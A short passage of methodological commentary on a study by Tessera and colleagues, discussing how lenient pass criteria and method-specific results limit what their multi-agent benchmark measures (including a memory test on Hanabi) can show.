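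The passing rule is also lenient. Tessera and colleagues count a scenario as a pass if any agent under any of the four training set-ups exceeds the shuffled average. If there were no link, each estimate would exceed that average about half the time, and at least one of four independent estimates would do so 94 per cent of the time. Failures on the last three measures are therefore more informative than passes. The test of whether memory raises the return is stricter, because it requires a statistically significant gain.

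Tessera and colleagues point out that their measures describe what particular methods learned, and that a stronger method might behave differently. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to rely on hints, but memory gave no significant advantage because neither method learned to use it. A scenario can therefore fail the memory test even if better agents would need memory to play it well.
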